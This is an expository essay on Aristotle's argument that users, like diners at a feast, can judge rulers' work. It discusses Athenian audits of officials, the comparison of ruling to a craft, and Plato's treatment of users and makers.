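# Aristotle's user argument: judging rulers by results instead of by expertise

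## The question Aristotle was answering

The user argument is a short passage in the *Politics*, a treatise on cities and their constitutions by the Greek philosopher Aristotle (384–322 BCE). It holds that, for some products, the user is as good a judge as the maker, or a better one, as a diner judges a feast better than the cook. Aristotle used this argument to defend the powers of ordinary citizens in some Greek cities to choose magistrates (public officials) and to hold them to account. Critics of democracy found both powers absurd because they let amateurs judge officials whose work the amateurs could not have done.

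Aristotle observed these institutions as a foreigner living in Athens. He came from Stagira in northern Greece, the son of a physician at the Macedonian court, and studied at Plato's Academy in Athens. He wrote, or at least worked on, the *Politics* during a later stay in the city between 335 and 323 BCE, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Political Theory* (1998). Lockwood notes in *In Praise of Solon* that, as a resident alien, he had no right to take part in the democracy he was describing.

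### Who should have authority, and over what

Aristotle opens Book III, chapter 10 of the *Politics* (reprinted in English by Classical Wisdom with chapters 11 and 12) by asking who should hold supreme power in a city. He considers the candidates in turn and finds a problem with each. A poor majority might divide up the property of the rich, which would be unjust and would ruin the city, but a rich minority might also plunder the people. If only the good rule, everyone else goes without honour, because the Greeks counted public offices as honours. If the single best man rules, even more people go without. Making the law supreme doesn't solve the problem, since the law may itself favour the few or the many.

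Chapter 11 considers the claim that the many should rule rather than the few best. Aristotle offers what this report calls the collective argument, that people who are unremarkable individually may judge better together than a few excellent people, because each brings some share of virtue and good sense. He compares them to a feast to which many contribute, which is better than a dinner one person pays for. The user argument also mentions a feast, but there the many eat the food rather than bring it. He thinks the collective argument may hold for some groups of people but plainly fails for others.

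He then asks the narrower question of what the many free citizens who have neither wealth nor any special merit should have authority over. Hatzistavrou (2021), in *Aristotle on the Authority of the Many*, treats this as a separate puzzle from the contest between the many and the best, and points out that scholars have mostly focused on the contest. The user argument belongs to the narrower question, so it has to prove that ordinary citizens can choose a city's officials and examine what those officials have done, but not that ordinary citizens could run the city themselves.

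Aristotle thinks that if the poor share in the great offices, their folly will lead them into error and their dishonesty into crime, but that shutting them out altogether fills the city with enemies. He would therefore let them take part in deliberating and judging. His model is Solon, the Athenian lawgiver of the early sixth century BCE, who, like certain other legislators, gave the people the power to elect magistrates and call them to account but did not let them hold office singly. Under this division of labour, the officials would come mainly from the wealthy, and the wider body of citizens would choose and inspect them. Lockwood argues that Aristotle regarded it as the best available solution to the problem of popular participation.

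This was a large grant of power, and Aristotle himself raises an objection to it. It seems strange that lesser people should have authority in greater matters than their betters, and electing and examining magistrates is the greatest matter of all. Treasurers and generals had to meet a high property qualification, while people of any age and small means sat in the assembly that judged them. He replies that the power belongs to the court or the assembly as a body, not to any individual juror or member.

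This may not fit well with the collective argument. Aristotle defends Solon's arrangement by comparing the people's judgement to impure food, which is good for the body when mixed with pure food. Hatzistavrou finds this comparison incompatible with the earlier claim that some multitudes judge better than the best citizens, because it implies that the people's judgement does good only when mixed with that of their betters. If he is right, the collective argument supports Solon's arrangement less than its place in the chapter suggests, and the defence of the arrangement depends more on the user argument.

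Solon's arrangement is also better evidence of what Aristotle admired than of what Solon did. *The Athenian Constitution*, a history and description of the city's institutions, survives under Aristotle's name, though most scholars now think one of his pupils wrote it. Its account of Solon differs from the one in the *Politics*. In it, Solon fills the nine chief magistracies, the archonships, by lot from candidates the tribes had selected, and leaves the oversight of public affairs with the Areopagus, a council of former archons who sat for life. The poorest of Solon's four property classes received only a place in the assembly and on the juries. According to *Popular Sovereignty*, a modern study, Solon probably allowed any concerned citizen to bring complaints against officials, but the Areopagus still presided over the hearings. Most of the ancient references to the early regime date from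 the fourth century, some two hundred years after the events, according to *Eisangelia and Euthyna*.

### How an Athenian audit worked

The audits of Aristotle's own day are far better documented. A magistrate leaving office had to pass an examination called the *euthyna*, which Athenians considered part of what made them a democracy. In the fifth century, Herodotus already had a speaker describe majority rule as the system that assigns offices by lot and subjects them to audit (translated in Melissa Lane 2024). The idea that office-holders owe an account of how they have used their powers has since taken odder forms. Lane's *Plato and the Idea of Political Office* (2023) opens with the English town of High Wycombe, which still weighs its mayors in public. The ceremony was first held in 1678 to find out whether officials had grown fat at taxpayers' expense.

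The audit was the last in a series of checks on an Athenian official. Before taking up his post, he answered questions about his family, his treatment of his parents, his taxes and his military service, and any citizen could accuse him. During his term, auditors drawn by lot from the Council (which prepared the assembly's business) examined his accounts in each prytany, one of the ten periods of the official year.

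When he left office, the procedure had a financial part and a general part. Efstathiou's *Euthyna procedure in 4th c. Athens* reconstructs it roughly as follows.

The outgoing official handed his accounts to ten public auditors, amateurs whom the city chose by lot from all the citizens. Ten advocates helped them. They looked for embezzlement, bribe-taking and malpractice, and brought cases before a jury, which had 501 members according to an ancient lexicon that Efstathiou quotes. Even when the accounts looked clean, a herald asked whether anyone wished to bring a charge. An official who had handled no public money could file a written statement saying so. An outgoing official could not leave Attica, the territory of Athens, until the process was over.

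If he passed the financial audit, he then faced ten examiners, one from each tribe, each with two assessors. Each examiner sat in the marketplace beside the statue of his tribe's hero. Anyone with a public or private grievance could hand in a whitened tablet on which he had written his own name, the official's name, the offence and the penalty he proposed. He had three days to do so, or possibly thirty. The papyrus is damaged at the number and editors disagree, but Efstathiou thinks three is the better reading. If the examiner found a case to answer, he passed it to the magistrates who brought such suits to court, where the jury's verdict was final.

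According to *The Athenian Constitution*, an official whom the jury convicted of embezzlement or bribery repaid ten times the sum. For unfair dealing he paid the assessed amount, or double if he paid late. The city also took several measures to keep juries honest. Officials assigned jurors to courts by lot on the day, and used coloured staves to make sure each man went to his assigned court. Each juror voted with one of two bronze ballots, one pierced and one solid.

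The audit mostly examined an official's conduct, however, so it was not much like diners judging a meal. Efstathiou quotes the orator Demosthenes on what an ambassador should answer for: the reports he made, the advice he gave, whether he followed his instructions, whether he acted in good time, and above all whether he did it honestly. Demosthenes does not list whether the treaty turned out well for Athens. An official could pass his audit after a disastrous year if he had been honest and done as the people told him, and a successful official could fail.

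Athens came closest to judging officials on performance in its treatment of generals. It filled most offices by lot, which its citizens regarded as the more democratic method, but it elected its military commanders. In a passage that Lane cites, an anonymous critic of the democracy known as Pseudo-Xenophon remarked that the people did not want a lottery for these posts and saw that they benefited from leaving command to the most capable. In each prytany the assembly voted on whether the generals were doing their duty. A general who lost the vote stood trial, and if the jury acquitted him he returned to his command. Generals could also serve any number of terms, whereas a citizen could hold almost any other post only once. Retrospective judgement (a verdict on what has already happened) could therefore bring a general another term as well as a fine, while most other officials could only be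 penalised.

### Ruling as a craft

The case against letting the people do any of this rested on the idea of *techne*, usually translated "craft" or "art". A techne is an organised body of knowledge that has a definite purpose and that its practitioners, unlike outsiders, have learned. Medicine aims at health, and steering a ship aims at a safe voyage. Building, weaving and cookery are also crafts in this sense.

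Plato and those around him often compared government to medicine and steering, because in both crafts ignorance can kill, and people who would argue with a politician all day defer to someone who knows. In the *Republic*, Plato compares a democratic city to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm, deny that anyone can teach navigation, and dismiss the real navigator as a stargazer. In the *Statesman*, a speaker imagines a city that draws its doctors and captains by lot each year, binds them to written rules that a crowd has approved, and puts them on trial when the year is up. The passage parodies the Athenian audit. If it is ridiculous to treat doctors this way, and ruling is a craft like theirs, then the audit is ridiculous too.

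Aristotle could not answer by rejecting the comparison, because he relied on it himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes him as often likening the statesman to a craftsman and political science to medicine. He thought the likeness was imperfect, because a craft makes a product while politics is a matter of acting well, but that it held in so far as a lawgiver makes and maintains a system of laws. He also argued that a correct constitution serves the common advantage and not that of the rulers, just as a doctor practises for the patient's sake and not for his own.

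That point helps the defenders of democracy more than Plato's use of the comparison does. If the work of a craft is done for someone, that person has at least some standing to judge the result. So Aristotle draws his reply to the objection that only a physician can judge a physician from the crafts themselves, by turning to the people who use what craftsmen make.

### What judging by results needs

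Athenians had heard a similar idea about a century before Aristotle wrote, when the statesman Pericles gave the speech for the city's dead in the first winter of the war with Sparta. The historian Thucydides recorded a version of it. In English, its best-known line is usually paraphrased as "only a few can devise a policy but all can judge it". Translations differ in how sharply they draw this contrast. The older wording, in Thucydides, *Pericles Funeral Oration* (2020), makes the Athenians "able to judge at all events if we cannot originate". In a revised version, Thucydides, *Peloponnesian War* (2022), they are "at least able to judge, or even propose", which nearly removes the division between the few who devise and the many who judge.

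Pericles was also talking about judging at an earlier stage. He goes straight on to praise discussion as the necessary preliminary to wise action, so he has in mind citizens weighing a proposal before anyone acts on it. Aristotle's diner judges food that has already been served. This is easier because the diner doesn't have to predict anything, but it has requirements of its own.

Athens chose its corn commissioners, a board of minor officials, by lot. They had to make sure that grain sold at a reasonable price and that bakers' loaves were the proper weight. A citizen who had bought bread all year could judge the commissioners by results only if five conditions held.

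1. There is a shared standard. Buyers have to agree, near enough, on what the commissioners are there to achieve. Farmers with grain to sell may want something else.
2. The result is one that the user can perceive. A buyer notices the price at once. Short weight he may never notice, unless he owns a pair of scales.
3. There is a link from the result to the ruler. Bread may be dear because the commissioners took bribes, or because the harvest failed.
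4. There is a way to act on the verdict. The buyer needs something like the whitened tablet and the jury behind it, or his opinion of the commissioners changes nothing.
5. There is time to act. A charge at the end of the year can still recover stolen money, but it comes too late for anyone who starved in the winter.

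## How the argument from the user runs

Aristotle lists no such conditions. His user argument is a single sentence, the last of his replies to an imagined critic of letting the people elect and audit officials. Scholars cite the exchange as 1281b38–1282a23, using the page and line numbers of the standard Greek edition.

### Who may judge a doctor

The critic argues that only someone who could have cured a patient, namely another doctor, can judge whether a doctor treated that patient properly. Doctors should therefore answer to doctors, and people in every other profession to their peers. In a city, this would transfer the audit of magistrates from ordinary jurors to people fit to be magistrates themselves.

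The critic then applies the same principle to elections, arguing that geometers will choose a geometer well and people who know how to steer will choose a pilot well. He concedes that outsiders have some ability to choose in some occupations, but insists that they never choose better than those who know.

This last claim is harder to answer than the one about audits. To refute the claim that only a doctor can judge a doctor, Aristotle needs just one competent judge who isn't a doctor. To answer the claim that outsiders never choose better than experts, he has to show that they choose at least as well, since otherwise the city would get better officials by leaving the choice to the experts. If the two groups choose equally well, he can still favour the many because, as he warned earlier, a city makes enemies of the people it shuts out.

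The critic argues in Plato's terms. In the *Statesman*, the main speaker calls the captain and the physician the "images which we always have to use in portraying kingly rulers" (English translation from the online library Perseids).

Before replying, Aristotle broadens the word "physician" to cover three kinds of people. In Benjamin Jowett's translation, reprinted by Classical Wisdom, they are the ordinary practitioner, the physician of a higher class, and the intelligent man who has studied the art. In William Ellis's translation of Aristotle's *Politics*, the first makes up the medicines, and the second prescribes them and is to the first as an architect is to a mason. The third has studied medicine but never treats anyone. Aristotle says that every art has people like him, and that we trust their judgement as much as that of the professionals.

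Aristotle says at the start of *Parts of Animals*, a work on zoology, that an educated person can tell whether an expert is going about an explanation in the right way, even without knowing whether the explanation is true. This is a judgement of the expert's reasoning, whereas the diner judges the food by its taste and may have no idea whether the cook's method was sound.

Aristotle introduces the educated judge in the middle of the critic's objection, before the point about elections, though this judge is often counted as the first of his three answers to it. The educated judge shows that someone can judge an art without practising it, but Aristotle still lets the critic conclude that the many should neither elect nor audit officials. The critic can accept the educated judge without giving up much, because few ordinary Athenians had studied politics. Similarly, a panel that includes people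 who have studied medicine is wider than a panel of doctors but still leaves out nearly everyone.

### The many together

Aristotle then returns to the collective argument from earlier in the chapter, "our old answer" in Jowett's translation. Provided the people are not utterly degraded, together they judge as well as the experts or better, even if each of them judges worse alone.

Aristotle had earlier defended the collective judgment of the many by comparing it to a feast that many people provide. He also says that a crowd that meets together becomes like one man with many feet, hands and senses, and that the many judge music and poetry better than one man does, because some understand one part and some another, and together they understand the whole. He doesn't explain how their separate shares of virtue and good sense combine, which is the subject of most of the modern debate about the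 chapter.

One influential answer is that people pool what they know. Waldron (1999), in *Aristotle's multitude*, builds on the feast that many provide. On this reading the feast is a potluck dinner, to which each guest brings a different dish. Waldron imagines the Athenians debating whether to invade Sicily and combining what they know, with one citizen familiar with the coastline, another with the strength of the Sicilian forces, and another with what such expeditions cost. He says openly that he aims to exaggerate the passage's importance so that it can cast light on others. Cammack (2013), in *Rethinking Athenian Democracy*, describes Waldron's reading in order to attack it.

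Cammack replies that there is no evidence the Greeks held potluck dinners. Aristotle's word for the feast means only "collectively provided", and he contrasts it with a dinner paid for by one person, not one cooked by one person. She suggests that he was thinking of a public feast funded by a panel of rich sponsors. Athens had used such panels to collect its war tax since 378/7 BCE and to pay for warships since 358. More sponsors would mean more animals to sacrifice and so more meat, which poorer Athenians seldom ate. The comparison would then be about quantity, and the many would outdo the few because together they have more virtue, not because they have more varied information.

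Her account of the feast is a conjecture, as she acknowledges. No source records a panel ever paying for a festival dinner, and the historian Mogens Hansen holds that single sponsors always did. But she has a better argument against the pooling of knowledge. The tasks that Aristotle wants to give the many are elections, audits and trials, and in all of these, as far as anyone knows, Greek citizens voted without first conferring among themselves. Aristotle reports that most lawgivers forbade jurors to confer. If citizens did vote without conferring, discussion can't be what makes the many good judges.

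Cammack finds further support in Aristotle's remark that the collective argument might hold for animals too. Aristotle thought animals lacked speech, so she infers that the argument does not depend on speech. This evidence is less conclusive, because Aristotle then asks how some men differ from beasts, and he may only have been insulting the worse kind of crowd.

Hatzistavrou also rejects discussion, but he explains the contribution of the many differently. He thinks Aristotle has in mind the citizen-soldiers who govern in a "polity", Aristotle's name for the correct form of rule by the many. On this reading, the "few best" are the best soldiers among them, not people of perfect virtue. If they were perfectly virtuous, a city governed by the many would be better than a true aristocracy, which would contradict Aristotle's ranking of constitutions. The many understand politics less well than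 the few best, but together they have more experience, so they decide better on particular policies when the city adds up their separate judgements.

Ober (2013), in *Democracy's Wisdom*, looks for a middle way between adding up independent guesses and deliberating. In his model, which he draws from Aristotle and Athenian lawmaking, modestly competent voters weigh the reputations and arguments of experts in each field relevant to a decision, and then vote. These voters resemble the educated judge of medicine more than the diner, because they assess experts and their arguments before anyone has acted.

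Users play little part in these readings, which mostly concern the opening lines of the chapter. Hatzistavrou observes that even scholars who draw on the later part, such as Ober, focus mainly on the opening lines, and he leaves the later part to a separate article himself. Christopher Bobonich (2015), whom he cites, stresses how badly the comparison with impure food fits the opening lines. That problem also concerns the collective argument and does not affect whether a diner can judge a dinner.

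### Two feasts

The chapter has two feasts that are easy to confuse. At the feast that many provide, the many are providers, like the cook, because they supply the meal or the money for it. Aristotle compares them with a single provider, so that argument depends on their number. At the feast in the user argument, he compares the person who eats the meal with the person who cooked it, so this argument works even with a single guest.

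If the user argument works, it works for a single citizen, so it doesn't depend on the dispute about how a crowd's wisdom adds up. It also fits awkwardly with the rest of the chapter. Shortly before it, Aristotle says that each individual judges imperfectly alone, and shortly after it, he says that authority belongs to the court or the assembly and not to its individual members. But in the user argument, one householder judges a house better than the builder does, and Aristotle doesn't explain why a citizen who judges so well alone would need the others.

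One possible explanation is that a householder uses the whole house, while a citizen uses only a small part of what the magistrates do. A man who buys bread in Athens knows whether the price has risen but may know nothing about the state of the fleet, while a rower knows about the ships. The city would need to hear from all of them to judge a year's government, much as different listeners grasp different parts of a play. The user argument would then explain what each citizen knows, and the collective argument would explain why the city should ask many of them. Aristotle doesn't make this connection himself.

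### The premises

Aristotle says that people can recognise the products of "some arts" without possessing the art. His first example is a house, which others besides the builder know about, and which the master of the household, who uses it, will judge even better than the builder. In the same way, a pilot judges a rudder better than a carpenter does, and "the guest will judge better of a feast than the cook". Aristotle then declares the difficulty sufficiently answered.

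The conclusion he wants needs more than this. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Some arts have products that people who lack the art can recognise.
2. The makers of these products are not their only judges or their best judges, because the users judge them better.
3. Ruling is an art of this kind.
4. The citizens are the users of what magistrates produce.
5. To audit or elect a magistrate is to judge his product.
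6. Therefore citizens can audit and elect magistrates as well as experts can, or better.

Aristotle states only the first two premises, which are about arts in general. He never says that ruling belongs with housebuilding and cookery.

The first premise, that outsiders can recognise the products of some arts, is hard to deny, but "recognise" can mean either seeing that a building is a house, which anyone can do, or seeing that it is a good house, which is harder. The argument depends on the second ability.

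The second premise, that users judge better than makers, contains two claims. The weaker claim is that makers are not the only judges. This is enough to refute the critic who says that only doctors can judge doctors, but it is also compatible with judgment by a mixed panel of experts and citizens. The stronger claim is that users are the better judges. Aristotle needs something close to this because he is defending a system in which the people's verdict is final.

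The ambitious claim, that the user judges better than the maker, is true of some qualities and false of others. The user can better judge how well a thing serves him now, but he may have no advantage in judging faults that haven't yet appeared. A householder knows better than the builder whether the rooms are cold in winter or too small for his family, but the builder knows better whether a beam will hold for another twenty years. Similarly, a pilot can feel whether a rudder responds, but the carpenter knows whether he used sound wood.

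The three users also differ in how much they know. The householder is not quite a layman, because elsewhere in the *Politics* (in the 1999 edition of Jowett's translation) household management is itself an art, the one that uses the stores other arts provide. The pilot is an expert. The critic had used him as an example of a specialist whom only other specialists could choose, and here he is a user who judges a carpenter's work. His example shows that one expert can judge another expert's work, which is how Plato had used the rudder and the flute, but it doesn't show that people with no art can judge.

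An ordinary citizen in this comparison is a passenger, not the pilot, and Aristotle doesn't say that passengers can judge pilots. He also doesn't say that patients can judge doctors, although the objection began with a doctor and that would have been the obvious reply. Of his three users, only the diner has no relevant training, so the case for the ordinary citizen depends mostly on the diner.

Jowett's translation makes the guest the judge of the feast, while Ellis's makes it the man who gives the entertainment. Ellis's version would change the argument, because a host judges a cook partly as his employer, and his authority would not depend on having tasted anything. The Greek word, *daitymon*, means someone who dines at a feast, so Jowett's "guest" is the better translation.

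### What a magistrate makes

The third premise, that ruling is an art with a recognisable product, most needs defending. It is easy to believe for some offices. An official whose job is to repair a wall leaves a repaired wall, and a corn commissioner's work shows in the price of a loaf. These results are similar enough to the houses and dinners in Aristotle's examples that users can judge them.

It is harder to say what a general or a lawgiver makes. In Book I of the *Politics*, Aristotle distinguishes production from action. A shuttle produces cloth, while a bed is only used, and he says that life is action, not production. Ruling seems to be largely action, since much of it consists of deciding and commanding well. At the start of Book III, chapter 12, he says that political science aims at justice, by which he means the common interest. This might count as the product of a whole government,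 but no single magistrate produces it, and nobody can inspect it the way they can inspect a wall.

Risse (2001), in *The Virtuous Group*, raises a related worry in a note. Aristotle's examples all come from crafts whose quality a person can judge without possessing the craft. But Aristotle elsewhere calls politics a science, and it seems doubtful that laypeople can judge a science. Risse dismisses the worry on the grounds that Aristotle doesn't systematically separate arts from sciences when he writes about politics.

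That deals with the vocabulary, but the difficulty remains. The critic had named geometry, and a person who knows no geometry can't tell a valid proof from an invalid one by using it. Outsiders can recognise good cookery but not good geometry, and Aristotle needs ruling to resemble cookery. By writing "some arts", he concedes that not every art does. Some offices probably resemble cookery and others don't, in which case the user argument supports popular judgement of the corn commissioners more firmly than of a lawgiver.

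The fourth premise, that citizens are the users, is true but incomplete. What Athenian magistrates did also affected women, slaves and resident foreigners, none of whom could vote at an audit. Aristotle was a resident foreigner. Cammack points out that wealthy foreign residents had to perform some of the festival offices, and thinks Aristotle may have done so. If using a product is what qualifies someone to judge it, he was as well qualified as his citizen neighbours. The user argument can't explain why the city should listen only to citizens, so Aristotle has to take this restriction from somewhere else.

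The fifth premise, that auditing or electing a magistrate means judging his product, fits neither procedure perfectly. The audit was largely a search for theft and bribery. A citizen who walked on a well-paved road every day could not tell from using it that the official in charge had stolen a tenth of the money.

An election is partly a forecast, and a user's experience gives him less authority to predict results than to judge them. The satirist Lucian quotes a line from Plato's *Theaetetus* (in English at the online library Perseus) saying that if a man about to dine knows nothing of cookery, his opinion of a feast still in preparation carries little weight. The user argument is strongest when an official has finished his term, the citizens have lived with the results, and he is accused of doing the job badly.

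### Passages that pull the other way

Aristotle is less generous to untrained judges elsewhere. At the end of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, his main work on ethics, he criticises teachers who think they can turn their pupils into lawgivers by collecting well-regarded laws. He says that people with experience of an art judge its works correctly and understand how they came about, while those without it should be content if they can tell whether a work is well or badly made, as with a painting. He adds that laws are, so to speak, the works of the political art.

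The passage limits the user argument more than it contradicts it. The inexperienced person can still say whether the thing is good or bad, which is roughly what a diner says about a dinner and what a juror decided at an audit. He can't say why it went wrong or what to do instead. But the passage makes it hard to argue that he is a *better* judge than the expert, and it concerns laws, where Aristotle's argument was already weak.

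The discussion of music in Book VIII is a more serious problem. Aristotle asks there whether free citizens should learn to sing and play when they could listen to professionals. He first gives the case against learning. The Spartans claim to judge melodies correctly without having studied music, and if people had to learn an art to enjoy it, they would have to learn cookery too, which is absurd. But in the following chapter (1340b) he decides that it is difficult, if not impossible, for people who don't perform to judge performances well. He concludes that children should learn to play so that they can judge, though they may stop when they are older.

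Aristotle requires judges of music to have practised it, but treats the idea of cooking lessons for diners as ridiculous. His reason seems to be that music forms character. Everyone enjoys the common part of music, including children, slaves and some animals, but only people with training take pleasure in noble melodies. He mentions no part of a meal that only trained people can enjoy. The user argument depends on whether government is more like a meal or more like music. Aristotle thought that cities exist for the sake of a good life and that laws should make citizens better, which suggests that government is more like music. A citizen could then be right that he was well fed and at peace, and still miss what Aristotle considered most important about his government.

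Aristotle also thought that bad judges could spoil the art. Professional musicians play to please their audience, so a vulgar audience degrades both the music and the players. He says the spectator "makes them what they are". The user argument concerns only whether the user judges correctly, but a user with power over the maker also influences what the maker produces next. For example, a cook whose guests care only for sweetness will soon make all his dishes sweet.

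Books III and VIII can be reconciled, but only for some citizens. In Book VIII, Aristotle says that judges of music should have practised the art at some point, but need not have mastered it. Because Athens filled most offices by lot and seldom let anyone repeat a term, many of the men who judged a magistrate must have been magistrates themselves, and so met this standard. The citizens in the Solonian arrangement that Aristotle was defending did not meet it, because they never held office as individuals.

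## Plato on users, makers and what each knows

Before Aristotle, Plato had said in at least four dialogues that a thing's user knows it better than its maker does. Eduard Zeller, a nineteenth-century historian of Greek philosophy, credited Aristotle with the observation, but Paul Shorey pointed out the earlier passages in the notes to his translation of Plato's *Republic* (1930). One of the four dialogues even has a steersman judging a rudder. Plato's users are all experts, so his version of the idea is an argument for rule by people who know. In one passage of the *Politics*, Aristotle uses it in the same way, with the ruler as the user and the people as the maker.

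### The flute-player gives the orders

In Book X of Plato's *Republic*, Socrates argues for excluding imitative poetry from an ideal city, partly because poets and painters can depict things convincingly without understanding them. He says that a painter can paint a horse's reins and bit, and a cobbler and a smith can make them, but only the horseman knows what they should be like, because he uses them.

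Socrates says that everything has an art of using it, an art of making it and an art of imitating it. He argues that the user knows most, because the excellence of any tool, animal or action depends only on the use for which it was made or is suited by nature. If a good flute is one that plays well, the flute-player is best placed to judge it. He therefore tells the flute-maker which flutes respond properly and orders the kind he wants, and the flute-maker obeys, whereas the guest at Aristotle's feast has no such authority over the cook.

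For Plato, the flute player has knowledge. The maker has correct belief about which flutes are good, because he spends time with someone who knows and has to listen to him. The painter of flutes has neither, since he doesn't play and nobody instructs him, so he paints whatever looks fine to "the ignorant multitude". Moss's *What Is Imitative Poetry and Why Is It Bad?* (2007) explains that looks are a poor guide because nobody can see what a tool is for by looking at it, which means that much of what makes it good is invisible too. For example, someone who knows nothing about how cars work can still draw one that looks fast to a child.

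Shorey quotes an objection from the poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge, who thought that people who do a job for others generally know more about it than the people they serve, as a groom knows more about horses than his master. The groom probably knows more if the master seldom rides. A master who rides every day may know better how the horse behaves under him, which is the kind of knowledge Plato had in mind, but that knowledge comes from riding well and often, not from owning the horse.

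### Knowledge that comes from practice

Plato usually sets a high standard for knowledge, so it is surprising that he credits a flute-player with it. In the *Meno*, Socrates says that true belief becomes knowledge only when the believer has also reasoned out what is responsible for the thing's being so. Wolfsdorf, in *Plato's Conception of Knowledge*, takes this as a demand for an explanation, and argues that for Plato a complete explanation has to refer to a purpose. He discusses the slave in the dialogue whom Socrates questions about how to draw a square with twice the area of another. The slave reaches the right answer, that the first square's diagonal should be the side of the second, but Socrates credits him only with true belief because he doesn't yet properly grasp why it is right.

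By this standard the flute-player does better than the flute-maker. If someone asks why the holes should be where they are, the player can answer that the notes would otherwise come out wrong, which is an explanation by purpose. The maker can only answer that the player told him so, which is a good reason to believe the holes belong there but doesn't explain why they do. Wolfsdorf illustrates this difference with the oracle at Delphi, which gave Socrates a reason to believe he was the wisest of the Greeks but left him baffled about how it could be true.

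A flute player learns what he knows through practice, but it seems to count as knowledge because he understands what a flute is for. A player who could say only that one flute felt better than another might not have such knowledge, and the same might be true of a diner who can say only that the soup is bad.

A harder problem is that this seems to conflict with Book V of the *Republic*, where Socrates argues that knowledge and belief are different powers with different objects. The objects of knowledge include the Forms, which are single, unchanging natures, such as beauty itself, that the mind can grasp but the senses can't. The objects of belief are the many things people see and hear, each of which is beautiful in one way and ugly in another. When Socrates asks whether the same thing can be both knowable and believable, his companion Glaucon says it can't. But in Book X the player has knowledge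 and the maker has belief about the same flute. A flute is also something people see and hear, so on Book V's argument it is hard to see how anyone could have knowledge of it.

Shorey says in a note that the passage doesn't contradict Book V, but he supports this only with cross-references. Many readers have taken Book V strictly, to mean that nobody can know the things they perceive. In a later book, which Szaif reviews in *Plato's Epistemology*, Moss argues that Plato defines states like knowledge and belief by their objects. A strict reader must say either that the flute-player knows a Form or that Plato uses "knowledge" loosely in Book X.

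In her earlier chapter, Moss observes that Socrates doesn't mention a Form when he discusses users and makers. Shortly before, he said that a carpenter looks to the Form of the bed when he makes a bed, which hardly fits the claim that makers have only correct belief. Moss tentatively suggests that the flute player might know the Form of beauty or excellence, since he knows which flutes are good.

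Fendt, in *How to play the Platonic flute*, thinks that the change of example from the bed to the bridle and flute is deliberate. In the example of the bed, a god makes the Form, the carpenter makes a bed that follows it, and the painter copies how that bed looks. In the later examples there is no god, and human beings fill all three roles. The horseman's knowledge may come from trial and error, and the same person could use a bridle, make one and draw one at different times. Fendt also points out that a flute-player is an imitative artist, so Socrates gives the highest place to a member of the group he is attacking.

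Harte, in *Knowing and Believing in Republic 5* (2017), questions the strict reading of Book V. She argues that when Socrates says a power is "over" certain objects, he means that they are its assigned task, as a soldier has an assigned post. The power can still deal with other things. Sight is for seeing colours, but people also see houses and each other. Similarly, knowledge is for grasping Forms, but a philosopher who knows what justice is can also know that a particular action is just. Harte adds that Plato needs this to be possible, because otherwise it is hard to see how philosophers' knowledge would help them to rule.

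Her reading fits Book X better than the strict one does, because it allows one person to know and another to believe something about the same flute. But the player would still need to look to some Form. On Fendt's reading he needs only practice, which brings Plato closer to Aristotle. Even then, a user who can't play the flute has nothing to report.

### Experts who use the work of experts

Plato emphasises the user's expertise again in the *Cratylus* (1926 translation), a dialogue about whether names belong to things by nature. Socrates compares a name to a tool, such as the shuttle that a weaver uses. If a carpenter breaks a shuttle while making it, he models the next one on the form of a shuttle, not on the broken one. Although the maker here looks to the form, Socrates still thinks that the weaver is more likely to know whether the carpenter has put it into the wood. Similarly, a lyre-player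 knows best how to supervise the making of a lyre and whether the finished lyre is good, and a carpenter needs a steersman's supervision to make a good rudder.

According to Socrates, the maker of names is a lawgiver, and the user of names is the person who can best supervise him and judge his finished work. Socrates identifies this user as the dialectician, a person skilled at asking and answering questions.

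Plato lets only the few people who use names expertly judge them, although every speaker uses names. If names were like houses and dinners, any Greek speaker could judge them. Laws also have both expert and ordinary users, since officials apply them and everyone else lives under them. If Plato treated laws as he treats names, he would presumably let the experts judge them too.

A flute-player knows which flutes are good for playing, but that doesn't mean he knows whether a city is better off with flute music. Earlier in the *Republic*, as Fendt notes, Socrates bans the instrument from his ideal city. Someone therefore has to judge the player's purpose as well as the maker's flutes. Plato looks for the art that would do this in the *Euthydemus* (translated in *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1924).

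In this dialogue, Socrates and a young man called Cleinias are looking for the kind of knowledge that would make a person happy. They agree that turning rocks into gold would be worthless to someone who didn't know how to use gold, and that even immortality would be no advantage to someone who didn't know how to use it. They therefore want an art that combines making something with knowing how to use it. Flute-making fails this test, and so does speech-writing, because some speech-writers can't use the speeches they write. Generalship also fails, since a general who captures a city hands it to the politicians, much as a quail-hunter hands his birds to a quail-keeper. That leaves what they call the kingly art, or statesmanship. People who practise the other arts hand their products to the statesman, who alone knows how to use them.

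Socrates then asks what the kingly art produces. Medicine produces health, and farming produces food. A statesman might make the citizens wealthy, free and united, but Socrates and Cleinias have agreed that these things are neither good nor bad and that only some kind of knowledge is good. The kingly art must therefore make people wise. It doesn't teach them shoemaking or carpentry, so the only knowledge left for a statesman to pass on is the kingly art itself. He makes other people good, they make others good, and Socrates can't say what any of them are good at.

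Applying the user principle repeatedly leads to this regress. Each user takes a purpose for granted, so a higher user has to judge that purpose, and the chain can end only with someone who knows what everything is ultimately for. In the *Republic*, this is the philosopher who knows the Form of the Good, which Wolfsdorf describes as the basis of any fully adequate explanation. But when Glaucon urges Socrates to explain the Good, Socrates is reluctant and, as Harte notes, implies that he has only beliefs about it. The case for expert rule therefore rests on expertise that Socrates, Plato's spokesman, doesn't claim to have.

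Plato gives another reason to distrust makers in a story from the *Phaedrus* (1914 translation). Theuth, the inventor of writing, tells King Thamus of Egypt that it will make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memories. Thamus replies that one man is able to invent an art and another to judge whether it is useful or harmful. He says Theuth is so fond of his invention that he has its effect backwards, because people who rely on writing will stop practising their memories and become forgetful.

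Theuth is partial to his own invention, just as a magistrate would be if he assessed his own year in office. Thamus is a king who judges writing for his subjects before they have learned it, not a user himself, so the story supports having an independent judge rather than letting users decide.

### Who uses a government?

Plato and Aristotle agree that users judge better than makers, but they have different users in mind. Plato's horseman, weaver and statesman have each learned an art, and most of the things they use are tools, which are of little use to someone unskilled. If government is like this, its user is someone who knows what a city is for, and he should give the orders.

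Aristotle keeps Plato's example of the pilot but adds a guest at a feast, who has learned no craft. The dinner is the end of a chain of crafts running from the farmer to the cook. The guest doesn't use it to make anything else, so the regress in the *Euthydemus* doesn't arise. No higher user can overrule him, except perhaps a doctor, as Plato argues in the *Gorgias*. If what rulers produce is like a dinner, the people who live with it can judge it.

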